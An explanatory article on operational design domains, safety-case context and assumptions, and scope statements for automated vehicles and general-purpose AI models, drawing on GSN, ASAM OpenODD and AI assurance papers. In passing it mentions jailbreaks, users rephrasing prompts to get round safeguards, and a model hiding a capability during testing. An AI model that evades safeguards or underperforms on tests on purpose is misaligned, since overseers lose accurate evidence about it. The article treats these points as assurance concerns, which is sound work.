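# Operational design domains and deployment-context assumptions in AI safety arguments

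## What a safety argument covers and what an operational design domain is

A safety argument, also known as a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In many industries, reviewing and accepting such arguments is central to safety assurance. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function. The term comes from automated driving, where the ODD defines the environment that the safety argument covers. For example, a company's safety argument for a driverless taxi covers only certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. A safety argument for a general-purpose AI model also needs limits, but how well a concept based on driving conditions fits such a model is an open question.

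### Claims, evidence, context and assumptions

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, now publishes it as a standard. A GSN diagram puts the main claim at the top, breaks it into smaller claims, and ends each branch in evidence such as a test report. Engineers can attach context and assumptions to the side of any claim. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the reason: "Claims can only be asserted to be true in a specified context."

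*Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) reproduces a safety argument by Hawkins and colleagues for an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Five smaller claims support it, one for each credible hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the materials. The main claim can't be tested on its own because it doesn't define "adequately safe" or "routine use". If a tester found that the pump overdoses a patient who wears it in a sauna, they couldn't tell whether this refutes the claim without knowing whether a sauna counts as routine use and how rare overdoses must be for the pump to be adequately safe. Hawkins and colleagues attach the missing information as context: the design documents, the types of patient and places of use, and definitions of the two vague phrases. The tester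 can use this context to check whether the claim covers use in a sauna.

Context and assumptions look alike in a diagram, but the standard distinguishes them. Context defines or constrains the scope of a claim. An assumption is a statement that its writer has deliberately left unsubstantiated, and the claim holds only if the assumption does. The description of patient types is context for the pump. "Patients do not alter the pump" would be an assumption if it were left unsupported. If a patient did alter the pump, the test results would describe a different device from the one in use. Hawkins and colleagues support the statement with the absence of tampering reports and with consistency checks inside the pump that would probably reveal tampering.

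Writers of safety arguments sometimes confuse context with assumptions. Graydon cites an example from the GSN standard in which an engineer claims a failure rate below one in a million per year and attaches "System has no common mode failures" as context. (A common mode failure is one cause that disables several components at once.) The standard treats this as a mistake and puts the statement in an assumption box instead. The statement could be false, and if one severed cable can disable both the main system and its backup, the calculated failure rate is invalid.

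Graydon thinks the notation itself makes the confusion likely. A context box reading "Control System Definition" could be an assertion that the system in operation matches its definition, a label identifying which system the argument concerns, or a pointer to a document with details. Only the assertion can be false and so invalidate the argument. He was writing about an earlier edition, but the 2021 text is still unclear. SCSC says there that context fixes scope, as a label would, and in the next sentence that it makes an assertion, as a claim would.

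One way to identify assumptions is to ask whether each condition could be false in practice. If it could, it is an assumption and someone has to check it. A context assumption is an assumption about users, inputs, connections or setting, and despite its name it belongs with GSN's assumptions. An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim, so one false assumption at the top can undermine evidence several levels down.

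### Conditions of design, of use and of deployment

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International, the engineering association whose standard J3016 sorts driving automation into levels. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, quotes it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". The definition includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and features of traffic or road that must be present or absent. Every automated vehicle below level 5, the highest, has some limit of this kind.

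An ODD belongs to one feature of one design. A new sensor changes it, and engineers can widen it over time, as robotaxi companies do. A highway feature that works by day and by night has a single ODD that includes both conditions, according to the concept paper for OpenODD. OpenODD is an ODD language from the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), an industry body that writes formats for automotive testing.

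The ODD is easy to confuse with two related concepts. The operational domain is the set of conditions that the system actually meets, including any it was not designed for. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where its owner plans to deploy it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the target domain as the real-world conditions that the system "may experience during its deployment", and notes that some of them may lie outside the ODD. Autonomous Vehicle International (2026) reports that a Volkswagen engineering manager told a seminar that the industry is not always clear on its ODD vocabulary. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025, with separate models for each of the three domains.

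A safety team can compare the target domain with the operational design domain (ODD) before any vehicle arrives. ASAM gives a hypothetical example with a city and a vehicle.

| Attribute | What the city contains | What the vehicle can handle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Traffic up to 60 km/h | Driving at up to 50 km/h | None, if it copes with others at 60 |
| Traffic density | Low, medium, high | Low, medium | High density |
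| Road users | No lorries | No cyclists | Cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, rain, fog, snow | Sun, rain | Fog and snow |

ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself in this city. The speed row shows why the comparison takes judgement. A slow vehicle is acceptable on streets where others go faster, but a highway that admits only vehicles capable of 60 km/h would exclude it. ASAM calls both columns an "ODD", but by its own distinction the city's column is a target operational domain, because nobody designed the city to function with automated cars.

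### Shakeri's formal version

Shakeri objects that the SAE definition leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and never relates the ODD to the operational domain. He repairs the definition using some basic set theory.

He starts with attributes, each of which has a type that fixes the values it can take. Road type is one of {motorway, regional, rural}. Presence of a pedestrian is true or false. Speed is a real number. The operational domain is the product of the types, that is, every possible combination of values:

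OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Three road types and two values for pedestrians give six combinations. Adding speed makes the number infinite, so nobody can define an ODD by listing its members. An engineer instead writes a specification, which is a finite set of statements that each compare one attribute with one value, combined using "not" and "and". The ODD is the subset of the operational domain for which the specification is true.

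Shakeri uses "operational domain" more broadly than ASAM does, to mean the whole space of conditions that could occur. He calls the single combination that the sensors measure at the current place and time the "current operational domain".

His worked example is a vehicle that may operate on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. In symbols:

(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

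| Road | Pedestrian present | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | No | 55 km/h | Inside |
| Motorway | No | 80 km/h | Outside: speed |
| Rural | No | 40 km/h | Outside: road type |
| Motorway | Yes | 40 km/h | Outside: pedestrian |
| Motorway | No | Exactly 60 km/h | Inside by the sentence, outside by the formula |

The last row reflects a slip in the paper, whose prose says "up to" where its symbols mean "strictly below". Formal notation is useful for exposing this kind of ambiguity. The mismatch in the pedestrian row is more serious. A motorway where the law prohibits pedestrians satisfies the sentence even while someone is walking along the hard shoulder, but the formula tests whether a person is there. If the phrase is a legal rule, the safety argument assumes that people obey the prohibition, whereas if it is a fact about the road, the vehicle has something to measure. Whoever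 writes a boundary has to choose between these readings for every condition in it.

Statements in an ODD can also depend on one another. One of ASAM's examples permits speeds up to 80 km/h, but only 40 km/h in heavy fog. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, though his "not" and "and" can already express this one as "not (heavy fog and speed above 40)". An ODD therefore need not be a list of separate limits, since a speed that is safe in some conditions can be unsafe in others.

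People choose the attributes that the formalism takes as given. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, think this is where the approach fails for machine learning. When engineers build a physical component for a temperature range, they can check with a thermometer whether it has left that range. A neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions under which it performs well may not correspond at all to categories such as "rain" or "rural road". They give the example of an image recogniser that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They propose examining the trained network to find its real domain and comparing that with the written one. Theirs is a position paper that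 reports no experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible the idea is. Even if it isn't feasible, a vehicle can still meet every condition in its specification and be in a situation its software handles badly.

### What a specification does not mention

Shakeri's example contains no statement about weather, so whether the vehicle may drive in snow depends on the type of specification. A permissive specification allows any condition it does not mention, including snow, while a restrictive one excludes it. A blank specification would therefore allow every condition in the vocabulary in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode.

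Reading an ODD permissively or restrictively can change the conclusion. In the city comparison, ASAM reads the city's entry permissively. The entry excludes only lorries, so cyclists may be present, and ASAM counts them as a gap. The city's entry also lists on-ramps, off-ramps and highway exits, which ASAM does not count as gaps. The vehicle's entry does not mention them, so on a restrictive reading of the vehicle's ODD they are another reason to keep the vehicle out of the city.

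ASAM leans towards restrictive mode for the specification as a whole, but accepts that permissive mode is useful for describing very wide domains. Its main reason, taken from the driving-scenario catalogue project MUSICC, is that engineers are unlikely to have designed a vehicle specifically for a feature they did not foresee, so a permissive specification fits poorly with the SAE definition. Restrictive mode takes more effort to write, because the writer must list every permitted item unless the language allows shorthand such as "rural roads except motorways".

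The modes also behave differently when the vocabulary grows. ASAM gives the example of adding "cloudburst" to a rainfall scale of low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. A restrictive specification that permits low and medium rain still excludes cloudbursts without any edit. A permissive specification includes them as soon as the term is added, unless its writer excludes them, so the permitted conditions can widen without any new testing.

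Vocabularies keep growing because no list of attributes is complete. ASAM takes this point from PAS 1883, a British taxonomy of driving conditions, and explains that the world is an open context, so nobody can specify every aspect of it beforehand. A writer can still be complete relative to a chosen vocabulary by placing every attribute in it either inside or outside the boundary, and a reviewer can check this mechanically. Judging whether the vocabulary omits something dangerous takes experience and argument.

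### More than an area on a map

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists the minimum that a description of an operational design domain (ODD) should cover, to correct the tendency of people outside the field to picture an ODD as a bounded area plus some weather. An excerpt on Koopman's blog, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), opens with Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh, unofficially the steepest street in the world. It is less than four miles from downtown, its top half is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. An ODD defined by a circle around the city centre could easily include this street.

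The list has eight entries:

- terrain, including slope, camber, friction and road roughness, which can change sharply over a short distance
- weather and other environmental conditions, down to glare, vibration and electromagnetic interference
- infrastructure such as lane markings, traffic lights and keep-out zones
- rules of engagement, which take in traffic law, social norms and the signals by which road users negotiate who goes first
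- differences between regions and countries, such as blue stop signs or the side of the road
- communications, with their bandwidth, delay and reliability
- the detail and freshness of map data, including temporary changes such as construction zones
- the expected distribution of all these things, including what is rare but still in scope

Only some of these conditions would appear on a map. Social norms are included because a vehicle that misreads another driver's wave can get into trouble on a road it otherwise handles well. The entry on distributions adds information that Shakeri's sets lack, since they record only whether a combination of conditions is in or out. Toll booths and police stops may both be in, but a safety argument must also account for how often they occur, because a weakness that hardly matters on one route can dominate the risk on another. Koopman and Fratrik also call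 for special attention to equipment limits, such as the lowest light in which a camera works.

They concede that any such list is unlikely to be complete. A reader commenting on the blog post suggested adding an assessment of opportunities for malicious exploitation.

### Leaving the domain

Domain exit occurs when a system operates in conditions outside its ODD, or outside whatever written scope its safety argument has. A car that drives from clear air into fog may have left its domain without crossing a geographic boundary.

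The vehicle's sensors measure the current conditions, and its software checks them against the specification. If the conditions fall outside it, the international standard ISO 34503, as Shakeri quotes it, gives two possible responses. The system can issue a transition demand, which asks the human driver to take over, or it can begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic fallback such as a controlled stop in a safe place. If there is no human driver, only the manoeuvre is possible. ASAM wants every condition in a specification to resolve to either in or out because software cannot use a vague condition such as "rather foggy" to decide when to start a fallback.

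This is difficult in practice. Sensors make errors, and Shakeri leaves to further work how to allow for them and how long a statement may be false before it matters. Ryan and McDermid likewise ask whether a single brief lapse is tolerable. The car will also miss some exits from the domain. For example, a car with no smoke detector cannot evaluate a statement about smoke. Even when the car detects an exit, the fallback manoeuvre begins after conditions have passed the boundary, so either the boundary must be set some way inside the equipment's real limits, or the fallback needs its own evidence from conditions beyond the boundary.

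Some exits from an ODD are foreseeable. One of the needs ASAM gathered for its language is that of a road operator who wants to warn vehicles when their chosen route is likely to exceed their ODD, so that they can take another road instead of stopping on that one.

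## Choosing what the boundary is drawn around: model, product or application

A driving ODD belongs to one feature of one vehicle, so whoever writes the safety argument already knows what it covers. For a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and go into many products, someone has to choose what the argument covers. Suppose a developer offers a language model to the public as a chat assistant and also sells access to a software company, the integrator, which builds the model into a tool for hospitals. Some hospitals use the tool to summarise discharge notes, and others use it to draft replies to patients. A safety argument could cover the model, one of the two products, or a single application such as summarising notes. The choice affects what goes into the boundary and who can write it.

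### One application at a time

Traditional safety engineering favours the application, because hazards lie in a system's surroundings and can't be analysed without knowing what those are. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Programmers are still expected to test their code, just as metal suppliers are expected to deliver good metal, but good code isn't enough to establish that an aeroplane is safe.

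Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps in a traditional safety process. The first five run from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and all of them depend on knowing how the system will be used. A model developer usually doesn't know this, so the people who build applications have to carry out these steps. Aviation engineers still make mistakes in them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were flawed, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

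Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies this reasoning to general-purpose models. A model's risks depend on what people use it for, and the same risk can have different causes and consequences in different applications. A general-purpose model has so many applications that she calls assessing its safety without an operating envelope "intractable". She proposes defining an ODD for each intended use and assessing the risks of each use separately.

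She compares this with type certification, in which a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every domain, and she thinks insisting on solving that problem first for AI would be unproductive. The comparison has limits, since aviation does approve some parts separately, such as engines and propellers, although a language model has no fixed list of uses, unlike a propeller, which has one job. A chat assistant is also harder to confine than an aeroplane. Members of the public can ask it about their medication whether or not anyone has assessed that use, so a safety argument about one application needs either a way to prevent other uses or evidence about what happens when they occur.

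Khlaaf replaces the road and weather attributes of a driving ODD with five categories:

- application, such as law or human health
- users and agents, who include data labellers and the people whom the data describes
- vector, meaning the part of the system or the interface through which a hazard arises
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability or language
- assets, such as data, money and staff

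Assessors choose an application and then look for hazards in the combinations of the other categories. She gives three example entries.

| Category | Skin-cancer classifier | Self-driving software | Labelling of toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Human health | Transport | Marketing and advertising |
| Users and agents | End user | Model user | Worker who corrects the model |
| Vector | Training data | Source code | Training data |
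| Protected characteristic | Race | None | Gender identity |
| Assets | Data | System components | Staff |
| Possible harm | Missed cancer on non-white skin | Uncontrolled acceleration | Lasting mental distress |

Choosing an application first greatly reduces the work. Khlaaf's baseline lists contain 17 applications, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which give 2,261 combinations before counting users or vectors. Choosing a single application reduces this to 133.

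These categories don't amount to an ODD as vehicle engineers use the term. Source code and training data are parts of the system, not conditions it encounters in operation. In the skin-cancer entry, "race" identifies who could be harmed, but it doesn't put any patient inside or outside the boundary. The hospital still has to decide whether it may use the classifier on skin tones that were scarce in the training data. The taxonomy is therefore better for finding hazards than for setting the boundary, which assessors have to define themselves from what they find. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, although her risk index depends on it.

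### A model argument that feeds a system argument

When each application has its own safety argument, a failure that the applications share can be left out of all of them. If the booking systems for trains, ships and aeroplanes used the same model, they could fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, think national AI regulators should study such cases, because a shipping regulator has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to look beyond shipping.

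They use "downstream safety" for the traditional assessment of a product in its context of use, and "upstream safety" for developers' work on a model's general capabilities, such as its ability to help with a cyberattack. They illustrate the need for downstream work with a humanoid robot, whose hazards and controls depend on where it is used. In a care home it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

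Upstream and downstream engineers also work with very different failure rates. A downstream target might be one unsafe failure in a million hours or fewer. In the model evaluations that McDermid and colleagues discuss, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded tens of percent of the time. They point out that how much this gap matters depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out. Jailbreaking a tool that can only reformat addresses matters much less than jailbreaking one with access to a hospital's drug orders.

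Downstream engineers would like developers to tell them how a model fails. Existing research describes very general causes, such as distributional shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training, so engineers have to work out what these causes mean for their own application. For a car trained in France and sent to Germany, McDermid and colleagues ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. They suggest that developers describe classes of deviation that engineers could use as prompts in a hazard study, but they call the idea speculative. Deviations are often hard to define for a general-purpose model because it is unclear what the correct behaviour would have been.

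*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) arranges this exchange as a set of linked arguments. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

| Argument | Main claim | What it has to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected | To the system argument: which risks are acceptable, and to whom |
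| System | The whole system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life | To the model argument: safety requirements and a description of the environment |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets those requirements in that environment | To the system argument: evidence that engineers can trace to each hazard |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | To either of the two arguments above it: results of evaluations, audits and attempts to make the model misbehave |

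Habli and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Clinicians know that a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The researchers defined a sudden change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. The model recommended such a change in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for large changes and an extra input for the relative change in dose. The model's rate fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

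The researchers could do this because they controlled the training and knew the use. A company that buys access to a closed model controls much less. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), writing from the integrator's side in *What's Your Context*, say that the way developers build general-purpose systems can be too complex for assurance methods that rely on a specific context. In the hospital example, the software company could add a dose check after the model produces its summary, but to change the model itself it would have to ask the developer.

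Some behaviours, such as hiding a capability during testing, are worrying whatever the application. Habli and colleagues say a developer should show with high confidence that its model doesn't behave in these ways, but they advise against calling the result "safe" or "unsafe". The safety assessment comes as soon as the deployment context is settled. The BIG structure is still a template, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies on actual AI systems. They say that research on the general-purpose part is at an early stage and has not yet been independently scrutinised.

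### Assuring a component before anyone knows its use

Car manufacturers buy many parts from suppliers who don't know which vehicle a part will end up in. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the conditions it assumes, including what the rest of the vehicle will do, and produces safety evidence for those conditions. The integrator then checks the assumptions against the actual vehicle. If one is false, someone has to change the part or the vehicle, or repeat the analysis.

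McDermid and colleagues are doubtful, from experience, about using this model for AI, although it looks attractive because a developer could state its assumptions once and leave each integrator to check them. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars, and the team found it harder to cover all the possible arrangements than to analyse one actual design. A manufacturer might fit a motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one for each wheel. The arrangement affects the consequences of a fault. For example, a fault in a motor that drives one wheel could pull the car to one side.

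The supplier of a motor with four likely layouts can reasonably assume one of them, state that assumption, and leave customers with other layouts to do more work. This approach is harder to apply to a language model. A narrow assumption such as "the input is a hospital discharge note" excludes most customers, while a broad one such as "the user acts lawfully" gives an integrator little to check and little evidence to reuse.

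Computer scientists write this kind of bargain as an assume-guarantee contract. It is a pair (A, G), where A is a condition on the component's surroundings and G is what the component delivers when the condition is true:

A ⇒ G

For the hospital tool, A might be "the notes are in English and a nurse checks each summary against the original", and G might be "no summary that reaches the ward omits a drug". If a note arrives in Polish, A is false, so "if A, then G" is true whatever the tool does. The summary may still be perfect, but the contract is no longer a reason to expect it.

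*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies such contracts to agents, systems in which a language model plans and then acts through tools or machines. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. In its hypothetical example, a caregiver asks a service robot to visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it. The first layer checks the plan against the instruction and the house rules. The second assumes the plan has been approved and checks whether current conditions are inside the robot's ODD. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and caps the robot's speed in a badly lit corridor. The third controls the robot's movements, assuming the robot is inside the ODD and below the speed cap.

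The guarantees are probabilities. If each of the three holds in at least 99% of runs, all three hold together in at least 97%, because the failures can't add up to more than 3%. Bensalem and colleagues can't yet give such figures for real agents. Each step in a run depends on the steps before it, so the standard statistical methods, which need independent samples, don't apply directly. A developer who replaces the model also has to estimate all the probabilities again.

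Even a good estimate covers only the use that satisfies A. Suppose a component keeps its guarantee with probability at least p when A is true, and let q be the out-of-scope share, the fraction of all use for which A is false. For all use taken together, the contract then supports a figure of only

p × (1 − q)

With p = 0.999 and q = 0.05, the result is about 0.949. A perfect component would raise it only to 0.95, so raising it further requires either a smaller out-of-scope share or evidence about what the component does outside A.

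Habli and colleagues require evidence for two claims in their system argument, one about safety inside the defined operating context and another that the system "remains sufficiently safe" outside it. For a car, evidence for the second claim might concern its fallback manoeuvre. The hospital tool could detect the Polish note, leave it unsummarised and alert the nurse, and its makers would have to show that it does so reliably.

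### Claims meant to hold in any realistic setting

A developer could try to avoid this problem by showing that its model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, which is how McDermid and colleagues summarise the "inability" argument. Clymer and colleagues proposed this argument in 2024, alongside others that rely on control measures, the model's own trustworthy behaviour, or the judgement of a credible AI adviser. They expected developers to need different arguments as models became more powerful.

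"Realistic" needs a definition here, as "routine use" did for the insulin pump. Nobody can test every setting, so testers choose a severe one and infer that the model would do no more harm in milder ones. The inference is valid only if no realistic setting is worse than the one they tested, and this context assumption has at least three parts.

Habli and colleagues quote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which defines capability as the tasks that an AI *system* can perform and how well it can perform them. They add that such systems usually combine models with other software, hardware and people. Anyone who tests only the model therefore assumes that nobody will connect it to a tool that makes up for its weaknesses. If the model fails at long calculations, for instance, a customer could give it a program that does them.

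McDermid and colleagues say that the evidence that a model can't do something includes red teaming (deliberate attempts by experts to find flaws), fine-tuning, and an assessment of how good the red team is. The claim then means that this team couldn't make the model do it with the skill and time available. They question how strong such an argument can be without a full understanding of the model's internals, and they think such an understanding is unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models.

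Developers also make assumptions about users. Google DeepMind's framework, as Habli and colleagues quote it, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats, compared with other means. The non-expert must want to cause the harm and have the materials to do it. The phrase "compared with other means" adds an assumption about what that person could find without the model. Habli and colleagues conclude that such descriptions mix facts about a model with facts about society, and they want the safety argument to separate them.

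An inability argument also doesn't cover smaller harms. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model could stay far below that threshold and still leave a drug out of a discharge summary, so the developer's argument gives the hospital almost no help. Feakins and colleagues also object that developers argue for safety mostly at the moment of deployment. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, cite the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, and test results are only part of their evidence. As an example of a missing argument, Feakins and colleagues cite a published template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" is followed directly by evidence. The argument connecting the two would normally include assumptions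 about an attacker's tools and skill.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that worst-case reasoning is plausible when developers don't know the application. The nuclear industry does something similar with its "design basis", the worst environmental challenges a plant must be able to cope with. But Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 include no explanation of how the worst cases were selected. Other researchers have found quite different hazards in healthcare, law and education, including unfairness and economic harm. Inability arguments are most useful for a short list of severe harms whose worst case the developer has described and justified.

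### Whether the driving concept suits language

Approaches that rely on a boundary need someone to be able to tell when use has crossed it. This can be easy for a physical limit, because a speedometer shows both that a car is above 60 km/h and by how much. Bensalem and colleagues would like to use the size of the excess in "robust" contracts, where a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount instead of cancelling it. But this method needs a measure of distance, and they say that none exists yet for the meanings language models deal with. Counting changed characters doesn't work, because "5 mg" and "5 mcg" differ by one letter but by a factor of a thousand, while two quite different sentences can ask for the same thing.

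Bloomfield and Rushby offer a partial reply. Engineers often protect a complicated system by measuring a few simple things from outside. Reactor operators, for example, watch pressures and flows without sensing every detail of the core. An integrator can check which account is logged in, which tools the model can reach and how large a payment it is about to make, all without measuring what any text means. Such checks work for an assumption like "the model cannot send email", but not for "the user is not asking for medical advice", which requires a person or program to interpret the words. Reactor operators also know from physics which readings indicate danger, and there is no comparable theory for a language model.

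Language models also have users who may try to push them outside the boundary. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can rephrase the question until one version works, whereas fog does not adapt to a car's cameras. The out-of-scope share measured during ordinary use may therefore be a poor guide to the share under attack, because attackers choose inputs for which the assumption is false. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings, but argues that a safety assessment can include attacks by treating each threat as a kind of hazard. The integrator must still assume something about attackers' skill and persistence, and that assumption can go out of date.

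Ryan and McDermid object that a model's learned domain may not match the human description of it. This objection applies even when every user is honest and every measurement is correct. They say the mismatch mattered less for older systems because a human operator understood the environment in much the same way as the designers and could notice when conditions had left the intended range. They think more training data might close a few gaps while giving engineers false confidence about the rest.

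An experiment that Habli and colleagues describe supports the objection but also partly answers it. The experimenters gradually added haze or blur to pictures, or reduced their contrast, to find the level at which each of several small image classifiers failed. Performance fell at different rates, and the classifier that did best on clear pictures was not always the best in haze. Accuracy on clear pictures was therefore a poor guide to the real domain, but the experimenters could locate part of that domain by testing along a scale that people understand. The method finds only the problems that someone has thought to put on a scale, and nobody would have had a scale for the street art that Ryan and McDermid's image recogniser mistook for a bus. The experiment also tested only image models, and language has few conditions that a tester can increase gradually, as with haze.

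Ryan and McDermid would retrain a model only when a gap poses a severe risk and the surrounding system can't deal with it more effectively. Retraining can close the gap but also shift the learned domain in other places, and engineers may then have to revise protections they designed for the old model. An integrator could face the same problem when the developer updates the model, even if the integrator's own boundary definition hasn't changed.

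## Writing the scope statement and its assumptions

A scope statement is the written list of intended uses, excluded uses and context assumptions that accompanies a safety argument. The developer writes it for a model, and the integrator writes it for a product built on one. A reader should be able to take a real conversation and use the statement to decide whether the argument covers it. Writing one takes five steps:

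1. List the attributes that could affect safety. For a language model these usually include users, purpose, language, input type, connections to other software, autonomy, sector and human oversight.
2. Set the permitted values of each attribute, in terms that someone can check.
3. Decide how to treat values that the statement doesn't mention.
4. List the uses people are likely to attempt, decide which of them the argument covers, and find out what the system does when people attempt the others.
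5. For each assumption, record the evidence, whether anyone enforces or monitors it, and what follows if it is false.

### Values and defaults

Vehicle engineers already have software for the second and third steps. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote a driving ODD in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template gives each attribute a type, and often a range and a default. Lane width, for example, can range from 2.7 to 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7. Direction of travel has no default, so an engineer has to choose left or right before using the template. Skoglund and colleagues think engineers should explicitly set any value that is critical to safety.

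In a template for a general assistant, oversight and autonomy are good fields to leave without a default. If the template contains "a person reviews each answer", an integrator could keep that line for a product where nobody reviews the answers.

Different attributes also need different rules for what the statement doesn't mention. A restrictive rule suits connections, because the owner knows which tools it has connected. Purposes usually get a permissive rule with named exclusions, because nobody could list every purpose. A writer can rule out some unforeseen purposes with a general exclusion, such as any use where an error could injure someone before a person checks the answer.

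The statement should also name the model version. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that another company's model may change without notice. New versions also appear quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four successive Flash models with dates between 19 May and 2 September 2026. An integrator that tested its product on the first would have had three newer ones to consider within four months.

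### Intended, foreseeable and excluded use

The EU AI Act's definitions help with the fourth step. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of those definitions, defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Its intention is determined by its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A company therefore can't rely on a scope statement that excludes ranking job applicants if its advertisements show the assistant doing that. The definition applies to AI systems, and the Act's list has no matching term for a general-purpose model.

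The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require bad intentions. A nurse who pastes a Polish note into a tool meant for English notes is misusing the tool in this sense.

An excluded use is one the owner has chosen to leave out of the argument, although people may still attempt it. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, includes tests of foreseeable unintended uses among its minimum practices. If an attempt is very unlikely, such as using a chat window to run a power station, a sentence explaining why it is unlikely may be enough.

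An exclusion can shift legal responsibility without protecting anyone. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but a customer's employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. This would change the system's intended purpose and make it high-risk. Under the EU AI Act, the customer would then become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it, while the same model would still screen the applicants.

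### Enforced, monitored or only believed

An assumption is enforced if a control stops people from violating it, monitored if someone measures how often they do, and only believed if neither is true. Each status calls for different evidence. If an assumption is enforced, someone has to test the control, because a sign-in page, for example, shows that a person has a password but not that the password is theirs. A monitored assumption needs a limit, a way of sampling, and a person with authority to act when use exceeds the limit. A belief may rest on a contract, published research or the writer's own judgement, and the writer should state which.

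The table below is a scope statement for an invented product, a general assistant that companies buy for their office staff. "Only" marks a restrictive rule, and "any except" marks a permissive one.

| Attribute | Permitted | Assumption | Evidence | Status | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only adult employees of customers | Other people account for at most 0.2% of conversations | Quarterly check of a random sample of accounts | Monitored | The people in the tests no longer represent the users |
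| Purpose | Any office task except diagnosing illness, setting drug doses or ranking job applicants | Excluded purposes account for at most 0.3% of conversations | Monthly review of 10,000 random conversations | Monitored | Recalculate total harm, then block or test the purpose responsible |
| Language | Only English and Spanish | The filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages in other languages | 3,000 test messages, none missed | Enforced | People get answers in languages that nobody has tested |
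| Input type | Only typed text and text files | The upload filter rejects images and audio | Filter test before each release | Enforced | The text-only safety tests don't apply |
| Connections | Only web search and reading the customer's files | No customer can add a tool that sends, deletes or pays | Testers try to add one before each release | Enforced | A wrong answer can become an action, so disable the tool |
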